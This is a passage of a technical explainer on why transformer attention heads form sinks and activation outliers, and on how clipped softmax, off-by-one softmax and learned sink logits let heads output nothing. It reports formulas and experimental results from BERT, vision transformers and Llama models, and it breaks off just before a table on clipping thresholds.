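# Clipped softmax, off-by-one softmax and learned sink logits: letting attention heads output nothing

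## Attention, attention sinks and outliers: the background

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a vector of numbers, and updates those vectors over many layers to predict the next token. Attention heads move information from one token to another, and *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) built the transformer around them. Each head assigns a weight to every token it can read. The softmax function computes these weights and makes them sum to one, so a head has no direct way to contribute nothing.

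Three modifications relax that constraint. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023), by Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort at Qualcomm, introduced clipped softmax, which stretches the weights slightly beyond the range from 0 to 1 and then clips them back to it, so that small weights become exactly zero. The off-by-one softmax, which Evan Miller proposed in 2023, adds 1 to the denominator of softmax. Learned sink logits, which OpenAI built into its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025, replace that 1 with a quantity that each head learns during training.

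### One attention head, step by step

A token's residual stream is the vector that the network carries from layer to layer for that token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum. The sum starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that represents the token, and every attention head and feed-forward layer (a small network that processes one token at a time) adds its output to it. What one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

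From each token's residual stream, a head computes three shorter vectors by multiplying with three learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Queries and keys determine where the head looks, and values hold the content it can move. To update token $i$, the head first compares that token's query with the key of each token $j$:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The result is the logit, or attention score, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, which they suspected would leave softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. In a causal model, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the network sets the logits of all later tokens to minus infinity. Softmax then turns logits into weights, and the head averages the value vectors with those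 weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

Finally, the head multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream of token $i$. A layer runs its heads in parallel and sums their outputs, so it makes sense to study one head alone.

In the text "The old cat slept", with one token per word, a head updating the last token might have logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the four tokens. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.00 and 0.37, which add up to 11.48. Dividing by that total gives weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, which sum to one. If every logit were 10 lower, all four tokens would match the query very badly, but the weights would be the same, because each exponential would shrink by the same factor and the factor would cancel in the division. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a head can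 produce the same weights when all four tokens match badly as when one matches well.

### How a standard head approaches a no-op

A no-op is the case in which a head leaves a token's representation unchanged, or nearly so. For that, $r_i$ has to be close to zero. But an exponential is never zero, so every token that the head can read gets some weight, and $r_i$ is always a weighted average of value vectors. Such an average could vanish because the vectors happen to cancel, though the head would then need a fresh balance for every new text. The dependable route is to put nearly all the weight on tokens whose value vectors are small. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on language models that generate text by diffusion, derives this from the triangle inequality:

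$$\lVert r_i \rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$$

Suppose the value vectors in the example are (0.1, 0) for "The", (2, 1) for "old", (−1, 3) for "cat" and (1, −2) for "slept". The weights above give an average of (0.48, 0.43). If the logit for "The" rises to 6 and the other three are 0, "The" gets a weight of 0.993 and the average falls to about (0.10, 0.005). A smaller value vector for "The" or a wider gap between the logits would bring the average closer to zero. The leading explanation of what causes outliers starts with the pressure to widen that gap.

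Trained models do seem to work this way. The term "no-op" for this behavior goes back to *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which examined the 144 heads of BERT, a Google language model that reads text in both directions. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to a separator token that marks the end of a passage. An even spread would give about 1/64 to a token that occurs twice in a 128-token segment. Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to read, because heads updating the separator put more than 90% of their attention on separators and so had little chance to gather anything. They also found a head that links direct objects to their verbs and that, for words other than nouns, mostly attends to the separator. From layer 5 onwards, changing the weight on the separator would barely have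 changed the model's output.

That last result depends on the value vectors, which a map of attention weights leaves out. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) considered the size of the transformed vectors as well as the weights, and by that measure BERT gives little attention to its special tokens. Bondarenko and colleagues also found a BERT head that put almost all of its weight on separators, periods and commas, whose value vectors were small. On some inputs, the head moved part of the weight to other tokens and so updated only some of the representations.

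### Attention sinks

The separator token in BERT is an early example of an attention sink, a token that draws much attention though it carries little relevant information. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that both parts of this definition matter, since a token may also draw heavy attention because it is useful. In causal models the sink is usually the first token, whatever that token is.

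Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, gave the phenomenon its name after a striking failure. They scored models by perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Here $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always gives the right token a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5. To save memory on a long book, Xiao and colleagues let Llama-2-13B attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity rose to 5,158. When they let it attend to the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks still gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Xiao and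 colleagues argue that, because attention weights must sum to one, the weight has to go somewhere even when nothing matches, and the model has learned to put it on the first tokens. Removing those tokens therefore removes most of the softmax denominator.

Attention sinks form at the start of a sequence because the first token is the only one that every other token can read. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From Attention to Activation* by letting the first ten tokens in a small GPT-2 model all attend to one another. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token.

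*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) measured how common sinks are by counting the heads that give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention on average. In LLaMA3-8B 99% of heads do, and in GPT2-XL 77%. Strings of random tokens still produce sinks in 91% of LLaMA3-8B's heads. In that model, the first token also has unusually small value vectors, as a no-op requires. Its keys are small too, and its high logits come from the angle between key and query.

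Researchers disagree somewhat about whether sinks do more than let heads output nothing. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) argue that sinks adjust the strength of different heads' outputs from one token to the next and bias some heads towards short-range dependencies. This is compatible with no-ops, but it gives sinks a more active role in the computation.

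### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

An activation is a single number that the network computes while processing a text, such as one coordinate of one token's residual stream. People use "outliers" for two quite different patterns of extreme activations.

The first pattern is the massive activation, an extreme value at a few token positions, typically the sink token. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. At most four of the 40,000 or so activations in a layer's residual stream qualified, all of them in two coordinates of the first token and of the first period or line break. The massive activations act as constants that the rest of the network relies on. Their values barely change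 from text to text, and fixing them at their averages left perplexity unchanged, but setting them to zero in LLaMA2-13B raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.88 to 5,729.

An outlier dimension, by contrast, is a fixed coordinate of the residual stream with unusually large values across many tokens. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for coordinates with magnitudes of at least 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of token positions. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, they found about 150,000 such values per 2,048-token sequence, all in six coordinates. Models depend on these values too. Zeroing the outlier dimensions raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, compared with 0.1% for zeroing the same number of random coordinates.

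In the 2024 paper, Sun and colleagues found no overlap between the two patterns in LLaMA2-7B and 13B. They applied a version of the Dettmers criterion and found 10 and 25 outlier dimensions respectively, none of which contained a massive activation. Kaul and colleagues hold that sinks are also unrelated to the outliers that run across all token positions, although they grant that a link to the most extreme values, at the first token, is plausible. Many measurements do not separate the two patterns. Bondarenko and colleagues count any value more than six standard deviations from the mean of its tensor (an array of numbers, such as one layer's activations for all tokens). More than 97% of the outliers they found this way in BERT were at separators, periods and commas, which looks more like the first pattern. Sinks can also occur without massive activations. The 2026 paper by Sun and colleagues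 reports that a different arrangement of the network's normalization steps suppresses massive activations but leaves the sinks in place. A claim that a new softmax "removes outliers" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies which kind.

### Measuring outliers, and what they do to 8-bit arithmetic

Two summary numbers recur in the experiments. The infinity norm, $\lVert x \rVert_\infty$, is the largest absolute value in a vector or tensor. Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a set of values are:

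$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^2]\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of about 3. A vector of 1,000 numbers in which one value dwarfs the rest has a kurtosis of about 1,000. Multiplying the whole vector by ten raises the infinity norm tenfold and leaves the kurtosis alone. Figures from different papers are often not comparable: Bondarenko and colleagues compute kurtosis on the outputs of attention layers, Kaul and colleagues on the residual stream, one token at a time.

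These numbers matter mostly because of quantization, which stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and computing time. A common 8-bit scheme maps a tensor onto the whole numbers from −127 to 127:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{round}\left(\frac{127}{\lVert x \rVert_\infty}\, x\right)$$

To recover approximate values, the computer divides by the same factor. The largest value in the tensor thus sets the step size for everything else. Dettmers (2022), in *llm int8 and emergent features*, illustrates the damage with nine ordinary activations, quantized and restored first on their own and then alongside a tenth value of −67:

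| Original | Restored, without the −67 | Restored, with the −67 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| −0.23 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| −0.28 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.53 |
| −2.11 | −2.11 | −2.11 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |

The outlier widens the rounding steps from about 0.017 to 0.53, which makes three of the nine values round to zero and raises the average error from 0.003 to 0.14. Clipping the −67 would restore the fine steps but distort that large value, and the model often depends on such values.

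W8A8, which quantizes both weights and activations to 8-bit integers, is the hardest common setting because activation outliers must then be represented on the coarse 8-bit grid. Dettmers and colleagues tested a 13-billion-parameter model and found that 8-bit quantization with one scale per tensor raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08. Using a separate scale for each token lowered it only to 16.49, because an outlier dimension appears in nearly every token's vector. Per-token scales should help more with a massive activation, which would then reduce precision only for its own token. Dettmers and colleagues restored perplexity to 12.45 by keeping the outlier dimensions in 16-bit arithmetic, but this made the computation more complicated.

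Sinks and outliers also make these models harder to interpret. A map of attention weights can make the first token look very important when the head may be moving almost nothing from it. A few huge coordinates can largely determine how similar two residual-stream vectors look, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how the vectors of randomly chosen tokens tend to point the same way.

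## How heads that do nothing might create outliers

The leading explanation of activation outliers came from an attempt to make transformers easier to quantize. Bondarenko and colleagues noticed that outliers in trained models occur at the same tokens that heads use for no-ops, and proposed that the no-ops cause the outliers through a chain of steps. They designed clipped softmax to try to break that chain, so the reasoning behind it depends on how much of the explanation is correct.

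### The 2023 outlier analysis

Their language model was BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream of 768 coordinates. They fine-tuned it on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and ran the validation texts through the model. They recorded the outliers in the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11. All of the outliers were in seven of the 768 coordinates, most of them in two, and nearly all were at separator and punctuation tokens.

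To see what attention does with these tokens, Bondarenko and colleagues took the coordinate with the most outliers, number 180, and matched it to the third head, because each head works with a block of 64 features and 180 falls in the third block. This is the BERT head mentioned earlier, which approaches a no-op by attending to those same tokens. The match between coordinate and head is doubtful, because nothing in the architecture ties the two together. The blocks are slices of the queries, keys and values, and learned matrices compute every slice from all 768 coordinates of the residual stream. The tokens are better evidence of a link between the outliers and the no-op, because those with outliers also absorb the attention and have small value vectors.

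A small vision transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on ImageNet photographs, showed much the same pattern. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as tokens, so it has no punctuation tokens. Its outliers were on uninformative patches, often in the background, and over the whole validation set they were concentrated near the edges of the images. More than 99% of them were in ten coordinates. A head in the next layer put most of its weight on the same patches, and their value vectors were clearly smaller than those of other patches, though not as close to zero as in BERT. Bondarenko and colleagues suggest that the smaller model or the shorter training might explain the difference.

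Both analyses examined models that were already trained. They found outliers, heavy attention and small value vectors in the same places, but this doesn't show what caused what.

### Four steps from no-op to outlier

The hypothesis puts these observations in a causal order:

1. To leave a token's representation unchanged, a head learns to put most of its weight on a fixed set of uninformative tokens with small value vectors.
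2. Near-zero weights on all the other tokens require a wide range of logits.
3. Layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size, shrinks large values before they reach the next attention layer. The feed-forward network before it therefore has to produce huge values to keep the range wide.
4. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the gradient always favors a slightly wider range, and the outliers grow as training goes on.

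Step 1 is the closest to direct observation. Bondarenko and colleagues saw where the attention weight went and how small the value vectors were, and inferred that the head was avoiding an update. Later studies strengthened this inference by finding heads that are active on some inputs and idle on others. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) describes a head in Llama 2-7B that attends to many different tokens in computer code but almost only to the first token in Wikipedia text. Setting its output to zero made the model's predictions clearly worse on code but barely changed them on Wikipedia. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes a simpler head in Gemma 7B, which becomes active when the preceding token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, a special marker placed before the text. In the paper's example, the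 start token has the smallest value vector and the apostrophe has the largest.

It is less clear why the value vectors of sink tokens shrink, and Su and colleagues list this among the gaps in the no-op theory. Guo and colleagues offer a partial answer from a toy task in which a one-layer transformer needed its attention head at only three of 64 characters. Once the head puts its weight on the first token at all the other characters, any content in that token's value vector disturbs the predictions there, so training shrinks the vector. Attention to the first token then disturbs the predictions less, which lets the head put still more weight on it.

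Step 2 follows from the definition of softmax. Suppose one sink token has logit $s$ and $n$ other tokens all have logit 0. The share of the weight that the others receive, $\varepsilon$, and the sink logit needed for a given share are

$$\varepsilon = \frac{n}{n + e^{s}}, \qquad s = \ln n + \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

For a 128-token text with one sink, $n$ is 127:

| Weight left for the other 127 tokens | Sink logit needed |
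|---|---|
| 50% | 4.8 |
| 10% | 7.0 |
| 1% | 9.4 |
| 0.1% | 11.8 |
| 0.01% | 14.1 |
| 0% | infinite |

Each tenfold cut in the weight left on the other tokens requires raising the sink logit by about 2.3. Longer texts also require a higher sink logit. With 4,095 other tokens, reducing their combined weight to 1% takes a sink logit of 12.9.

Wide gaps like these do not alone require huge activations. Queries and keys in BERT have 64 entries, so a logit of 9.4 needs a dot product of about 75. Two vectors that point in the same direction reach that with entries of about 1.1 in size. The sink in LLaMA3-8B seems to depend more on this kind of alignment, since Gu and colleagues traced its high logits to the angle between key and query.

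Most of the burden therefore falls on step 3, which Bondarenko and colleagues inferred from the structure of the network. A small calculation shows how normalization could turn a moderate need into an extreme activation. Take a vector of 768 entries, of which 767 have magnitude 1 and one has magnitude $M$. A common form of normalization divides by the root mean square, so the large entry becomes

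$$\hat{M} = \frac{M}{\sqrt{(M^2 + 767)/768}}$$

$M$ has to be about 10.7 for the normalized entry to be 10, about 29 for it to be 20, and about 120 for it to be 27. The entry can't exceed $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, because increasing $M$ also increases the quantity it is divided by. But the network could widen the range of logits in other ways, by learning larger query and key matrices or larger values for the scale factors that usually follow normalization. The hypothesis does not explain why training would produce huge activations instead.

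Later experiments confirm one part of step 3, that the huge values come before the sink within a single pass through the network. Su and colleagues cite an experiment on a model whose layers choose among many small feed-forward networks. Removing three of the 6,144 networks, the ones that produced the most extreme activations, made the sinks collapse. When Guo and colleagues zeroed the first layer of a small transformer, the first token's residual stream returned to a normal size, and so did its logits and value vectors in the next layer.

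In their 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama 2 7B. A feed-forward network in the second of 32 layers writes them into the residual stream, where they stay until a feed-forward network in the second-to-last layer cancels them. Because a few coordinates are far larger than the rest, normalization turns every token with massive activations into nearly the same vector, whatever the text. The keys of these tokens are then nearly constant, and a head can learn queries that line up with them. On this reading, massive activations mainly make the sink's key predictable, which is somewhat different from stretching the range of logits.

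The same paper is also the best evidence that a sink doesn't need huge values. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each and varied the normalization. With the standard arrangement, 46.0% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a normalization step after each attention and feed-forward block cut the largest activation to 520 and left sinks in 44.7% of heads. Replacing normalization with a function that squashes each coordinate separately cut the largest activation to 153, with sinks in 61.0% of heads. Perplexity stayed between 9.8 and 10.1 throughout. So normalization matters, as described in step 3, but massive activations seem to be only one of several ways to build a sink. There are also rival explanations for the outliers. Guo and colleagues found that a small transformer kept its sinks but lost the huge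 residual-stream values when they replaced Adam, the usual optimizer, with plain stochastic gradient descent. Su and colleagues describe a proposal that outliers act as implicit scaling factors.

Step 4 is again partly mathematics. The derivative of each softmax weight with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i(\delta_{ij} - a_j)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. With two or more tokens this is never exactly zero, but it becomes very small once the sink has most of the weight. Suppose that the sink's value vector is zero and that any output from the head hurts the prediction. The output is then proportional to the leftover weight $\varepsilon$, and near its minimum the loss grows roughly with $\varepsilon^2$. Since $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $e^{-s}$, the gradient on the sink logit shrinks like $e^{-2s}$, and $s$ grows only like $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln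 t$ over training time $t$. Guo and colleagues proved this rate for a simplified one-layer model. Ten times as much training would add only about 1.15 to the sink logit.

Evidence from large models on step 4 is mixed. Guo and colleagues examined checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open language model, and found that the logit gap grew roughly logarithmically between training steps 10,000 and 100,000, although they class the result for large models as inconclusive. The size of the first token's residual stream grew linearly throughout training, which fits the hypothesis better. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, however, doubling the training data to 200 billion tokens raised the share of heads with sinks to 63.3% but lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 1,848. Turning off weight decay, which pulls a network's parameters towards zero during training, raised the largest activation to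 12,275, with sinks in only 33.8% of heads. The size of an outlier evidently depends on more than how long the gradient has acted.

### A proof that some sinks are necessary

Ran-Milo (2026) later gave theoretical support for the first two steps, proving in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention cannot solve a certain kind of task without a sink. The task imitates heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma. Each sequence starts with a fixed token and contains one trigger token at a random later position. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the first, up to and including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. Three coordinates of the input mark each token as first, trigger or ordinary, and the rest hold random content.

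For a single layer, the theorem states that any softmax model with a small enough worst-case error must, with high probability, put nearly all its weight on the first token at every non-trigger position after it. More exactly, for any tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error threshold below which the weight on the first token is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at all those positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof works by contradiction:

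- The first token can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero, so its value vector must be close to zero.
- Suppose that at some non-trigger position a fixed share of the weight lands on an ordinary token. The output there must also be close to zero, so this token's value vector has to be tiny as well. Cancellation between tokens does not help, because the model must also succeed on short sequences in which there is almost nothing to cancel against.
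- If this happens often enough, some pair of these tokens differs clearly in one content coordinate. Place each in turn just before a trigger. The correct averages differ, but both value vectors are almost zero, so the model cannot tell the two cases apart and makes a large error.

The argument does not apply to attention without the sum-to-one constraint. Ran-Milo constructed a head that replaces the exponential with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero, and divides by the number of tokens instead of by the sum of the scores. This head solves the task perfectly with no weight on the first token. Small trained models matched the theory on sequences of 16 tokens. At non-trigger positions, the first token received almost all the weight with softmax and almost none with ReLU.

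The proof's assumptions may limit how far it applies to language models. The theorems cover stacks of single attention heads without feed-forward layers, normalization or residual connections. For several layers, they guarantee only a sink in at least one layer at one or more non-trigger positions, and Ran-Milo found a head without a sink in a trained model with four layers of four heads. The task also requires an output of nearly zero in the worst case, whereas a language model may still work with some noise from an idle head. The proof doesn't involve activation outliers, so it doesn't support steps 3 and 4.

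### Sinks as a limit on mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that so many heads do nothing because too much mixing of information between tokens would make the tokens' vectors too similar to be useful. Attention mixes this information at every layer, and sinks slow the mixing by keeping many heads nearly inactive.

They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers, and they derive an upper bound:

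$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{a}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{a}^{(1)}$$

Here $x$ is a token's residual stream, and $C$ is a constant that limits how much any layer can amplify a change. The sum runs over all paths by which information can travel from $i$ to $j$. Each $\bar{a}$ is the attention weight along one step of the path, summed over heads, plus an extra term where the path stays on the same token. Attention weight on the first token doesn't contribute to any path between other tokens. More layers, more heads and longer texts add to the sum, so Barbero and colleagues expected stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts.

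As predicted, larger models in the Llama 3.1 family had more strong sinks, defined as heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention on average. These made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one. When a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B was replaced, such as "greatest" with "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors if the start token had been removed. That experiment is harder to interpret, because removing the start token can damage a model for other reasons. In the paper's own small models, trained with a start token always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

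Evidence conflicts on whether training with longer contexts creates more sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters and found almost no sinks at a context of 128 tokens and many more at longer contexts, with similar losses. In the much larger models of Sun and colleagues, the maximum context length made little difference: 42.1% of heads had sinks at 256 tokens and 46.0% at 4,096. But the share fell to 13.0% when they computed the training loss only on predictions made with at least about 1,024 tokens of context. They conclude that sinks mostly help heads ignore distant tokens when the nearby ones are enough. Under the over-mixing account, training on long contexts should instead strengthen sinks.

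The no-op and over-mixing accounts overlap. Barbero and colleagues themselves describe the sink as a way to build an approximate no-op. The accounts differ on whether a head does nothing because it has nothing useful to add at that token or because the network as a whole needs less mixing.

### What should happen if heads can be silent

If the four-step hypothesis is right, sinks and outliers should both weaken when a head can make its total weight nearly zero without a sink token. The head would no longer need a wide range of logits, and training would no longer push the feed-forward networks to produce huge values. Clipped softmax should also weaken step 4, because weights clipped to zero pass back no gradient.

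Ran-Milo notes that the proof that sinks are necessary extends to any attention mechanism in which the weights always add up to at least some positive constant and an extra token never raises the weight of another. The proof doesn't apply to the off-by-one softmax and learned sink logits, because their total weight can come arbitrarily close to zero. Sinks are therefore optional for the tasks it covers, but training might still produce them.

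On the over-mixing account, removing sinks need not do harm. Small outputs limit mixing, and a silent head produces them more directly than a sink does, because every path through that head gets less weight in the bound above. Sinks should fade on this account too, and heads should be silent more often in deeper models. Suppressing sinks would be harmful if the weights still had to sum to one. Ran-Milo likewise warns that penalizing attention to the first token in a softmax model may spoil the no-op or make the sink reappear elsewhere.

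A drop in sinks would therefore not settle which account is right. Outliers are a better test of the four-step hypothesis, because it fails at step 3 if the sinks disappear and the massive activations stay. Sinks and massive activations can move in opposite directions. When Sun and colleagues cut sinks to 13.0% of heads by training only on long-context predictions, the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470.

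## Clipped softmax and its results on BERT and vision models

Bondarenko and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training new models in which an attention head can give a token a weight of exactly zero. The BERT results fit the hypothesis well. Most of the improvement in the vision models comes from a different change to the network, although their results look almost as good as BERT's in the paper's main table.

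### Stretching and clipping the weights

The formula for clipped softmax has two parameters, $\gamma$ and $\zeta$:

$$\text{clipped softmax}(x) = \text{clip}\big((\zeta - \gamma)\cdot\text{softmax}(x) + \gamma,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

Here $x$ is the list of logits a head uses to update one token, and the clip function replaces values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The researchers fix $\gamma \le 0$ and $\zeta \ge 1$ before training. Stretching moves a weight of 0 to $\gamma$ and a weight of 1 to $\zeta$. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\zeta = 1$, the formula is ordinary softmax.

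The trick predates its use in attention. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through $L_0$ Regularization*, applied it to random gates that switch parts of a network fully on or off. Nagel and Blankevoort had also used it in *Up or Down?* (2020) to decide whether to round each of a network's parameters up or down during quantization.

A softmax weight $a$ becomes zero when its stretched value is zero or less:

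$$(\zeta-\gamma)\,a + \gamma \le 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a \le \frac{-\gamma}{\zeta-\gamma}$$

By the same reasoning, it becomes one when $a$ is at least $(1-\gamma)/(\zeta-\gamma)$.

For BERT, the main results use $\gamma = -0.025$ and $\zeta = 1$, with 128 tokens per text. Clipping therefore zeroes any softmax weight below 0.025/1.025 = 1/41, or about 0.024. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 1/128, or about 0.008. Stretching turns this into about −0.017, and clipping raises it to zero. Since this happens to all 128 weights, the head outputs exactly zero whatever the value vectors are.

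The weights no longer have to sum to one, and their total depends on how widely the head spreads its attention. The table shows what happens when a head divides its attention evenly among some tokens and gives practically nothing to the rest:

| Tokens sharing the attention | Softmax weight of each | Clipped weight of each | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.975 |
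| 10 | 0.1 | 0.078 | 0.775 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.026 | 0.525 |
| 40 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 0.025 |
| 41 or more | 0.024 or less | 0 | 0 |

Clipping barely changes a sharply focused head, but a head with diffuse attention outputs little or nothing. Heads can therefore perform a no-op easily, but none can take a broad average over the whole text, even where that would be useful.

A head can also keep its sink token and give all the others a weight of exactly zero. With two tokens, softmax is the same as a sigmoid (an S-shaped function from 0 to 1) applied to the difference between their logits. *DPMA* (2026), a paper on compressing models whose layers choose among many small networks, applies the same stretch and clip to a sigmoid and derives the input below which the result is zero, $\ln(-\gamma/\zeta)$. For BERT's settings, this is $\ln 0.025$, or about −3.7. Adding more tokens only lowers each weight,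 so any token whose logit is at least 3.7 below the highest one gets a weight of zero. If step 2 of the hypothesis is right, clipping therefore removes the need for a very wide range of logits.

### Why clipped weights pass no gradient

Training changes each logit according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that logit. The clip function is flat outside its range. If a weight is well below the threshold, a small change in the logits leaves it at zero, so the loss doesn't respond. Writing $c_i$ for the clipped weight and $a_i$ for the softmax weight of token $i$,

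$$\frac{\partial c_i}{\partial s_j} = \begin{cases} (\zeta-\gamma)\,a_i(\delta_{ij}-a_j) & \text{if } 0 < c_i < 1\\ 0 & \text{if clipping sets } c_i \text{ to 0 or 1}\end{cases}$$

Bondarenko and colleagues wanted this zero, because it should end the pressure towards ever wider gaps in step 4.

The logit of a clipped token can still receive some gradient indirectly, because raising it lowers the softmax weights of all other tokens, some of which may be above the threshold. The gradient disappears completely only when clipping sets every weight that a head uses to update a token to zero. The value vectors then get no gradient from that update either, because the head multiplies all of them by zero.

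### Results on BERT

Bondarenko and colleagues trained BERT-base from scratch on books and Wikipedia for a million steps. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in a text, so its perplexity measures how well it predicts those words and isn't comparable with the perplexities of causal models. After training, they used a simple form of W8A8 quantization, with one scale per tensor and activation ranges set in advance from 16 batches of training text.

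Clipping barely changed the model's normal performance but nearly eliminated the damage from quantization. It lowered perplexity from 4.49 to 4.39 before quantization and from 1,294 to 4.52 after it. The infinity norm fell from 735 to 21.5 and kurtosis from 3,076 to 80. Training took 93.6 GPU-hours instead of 92.8.

Two other groups trained BERT models with clipped softmax and got similar results. Liao and Monz (2024), in *Is It a Free Lunch for Removing Outliers during Pretraining?*, trained three sizes, from 35 to 335 million parameters. Hu, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Efficient Hopfield Layers for Large Transformer-Based Models*, used clipped softmax as a comparison for their own method. Each cell gives the value for standard softmax and then for clipped softmax:

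| Experiment | Perplexity | Infinity norm | Kurtosis | W8A8 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bondarenko and colleagues, BERT-base | 4.49 → 4.39 | 735 → 21.5 | 3,076 → 80 | 1,294 → 4.52 |
| Liao and Monz, BERT-small | 6.17 → 6.27 | 802 → 48.6 | 3,537 → 126 | 9,321 → 6.53 |
| Liao and Monz, BERT-base | 4.71 → 4.51 | 3,857 → 79.0 | 3,932 → 160 | 4,613 → 4.93 |
| Liao and Monz, BERT-large | 4.84 → 4.59 | 151 → 41.2 | 285 → 25.2 | 5.54 → 4.78 |
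| Hu and colleagues, BERT-base | 6.24 → 6.12 | 256 → 33.6 | 419 → 14.2 | 7.15 → 6.19 |

Outliers shrank in all five comparisons, and quantization did less damage. The kurtosis figures from Hu and colleagues are particularly relevant to the hypothesis because they come from the outputs of feed-forward networks and normalization steps, and feed-forward networks produce the outliers according to step 3. Bondarenko and colleagues instead measured the outputs of attention layers, which clipping changes directly.

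The size of the benefit is much less certain, because the quantized baselines range from 5.54 to 9,321. BERT-large with standard softmax quantized quite well, which surprised Liao and Monz. They had trained it with a lower learning rate than the smaller models to keep training stable, and this may partly explain why it quantized well.

The method of quantization matters too. The figure of 1,294 has a standard deviation of 1,046, and the standard model did far better with fewer bits when Bondarenko and colleagues chose the range of each weight tensor to minimize the squared rounding error. With 6-bit weights, its perplexity was 6.49. They explain that this choice of range also happens to trim the activations. The clipped model reached 4.56 under the same conditions, so it was still better, but by a much smaller margin. It also did better with 4-bit weights (4.90 against 6.52) and with 6 bits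 for both weights and activations (6.64 against 42.8).

Heads in the clipped BERT still seem to perform no-ops. Bondarenko and colleagues plotted the attention weights of several heads and found partial updates much like those in the standard model, but without strong outliers elsewhere in the network. The smaller attention weights were more spread out and the larger ones closer to their maximum. This supports the idea that a no-op needs outliers only when softmax cannot output exact zeros.

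Clipped softmax had limited success on language models. It failed on OPT, the causal model in the same paper, and Liao and Monz found that their clipped BERT-base did much worse than the standard one after fine-tuning on other tasks.

### How much to clip

Bondarenko and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$ for BERT-base, with $\zeta$ fixed at 1. The second column compares the resulting threshold with 1/128, the weight of each token under even attention:

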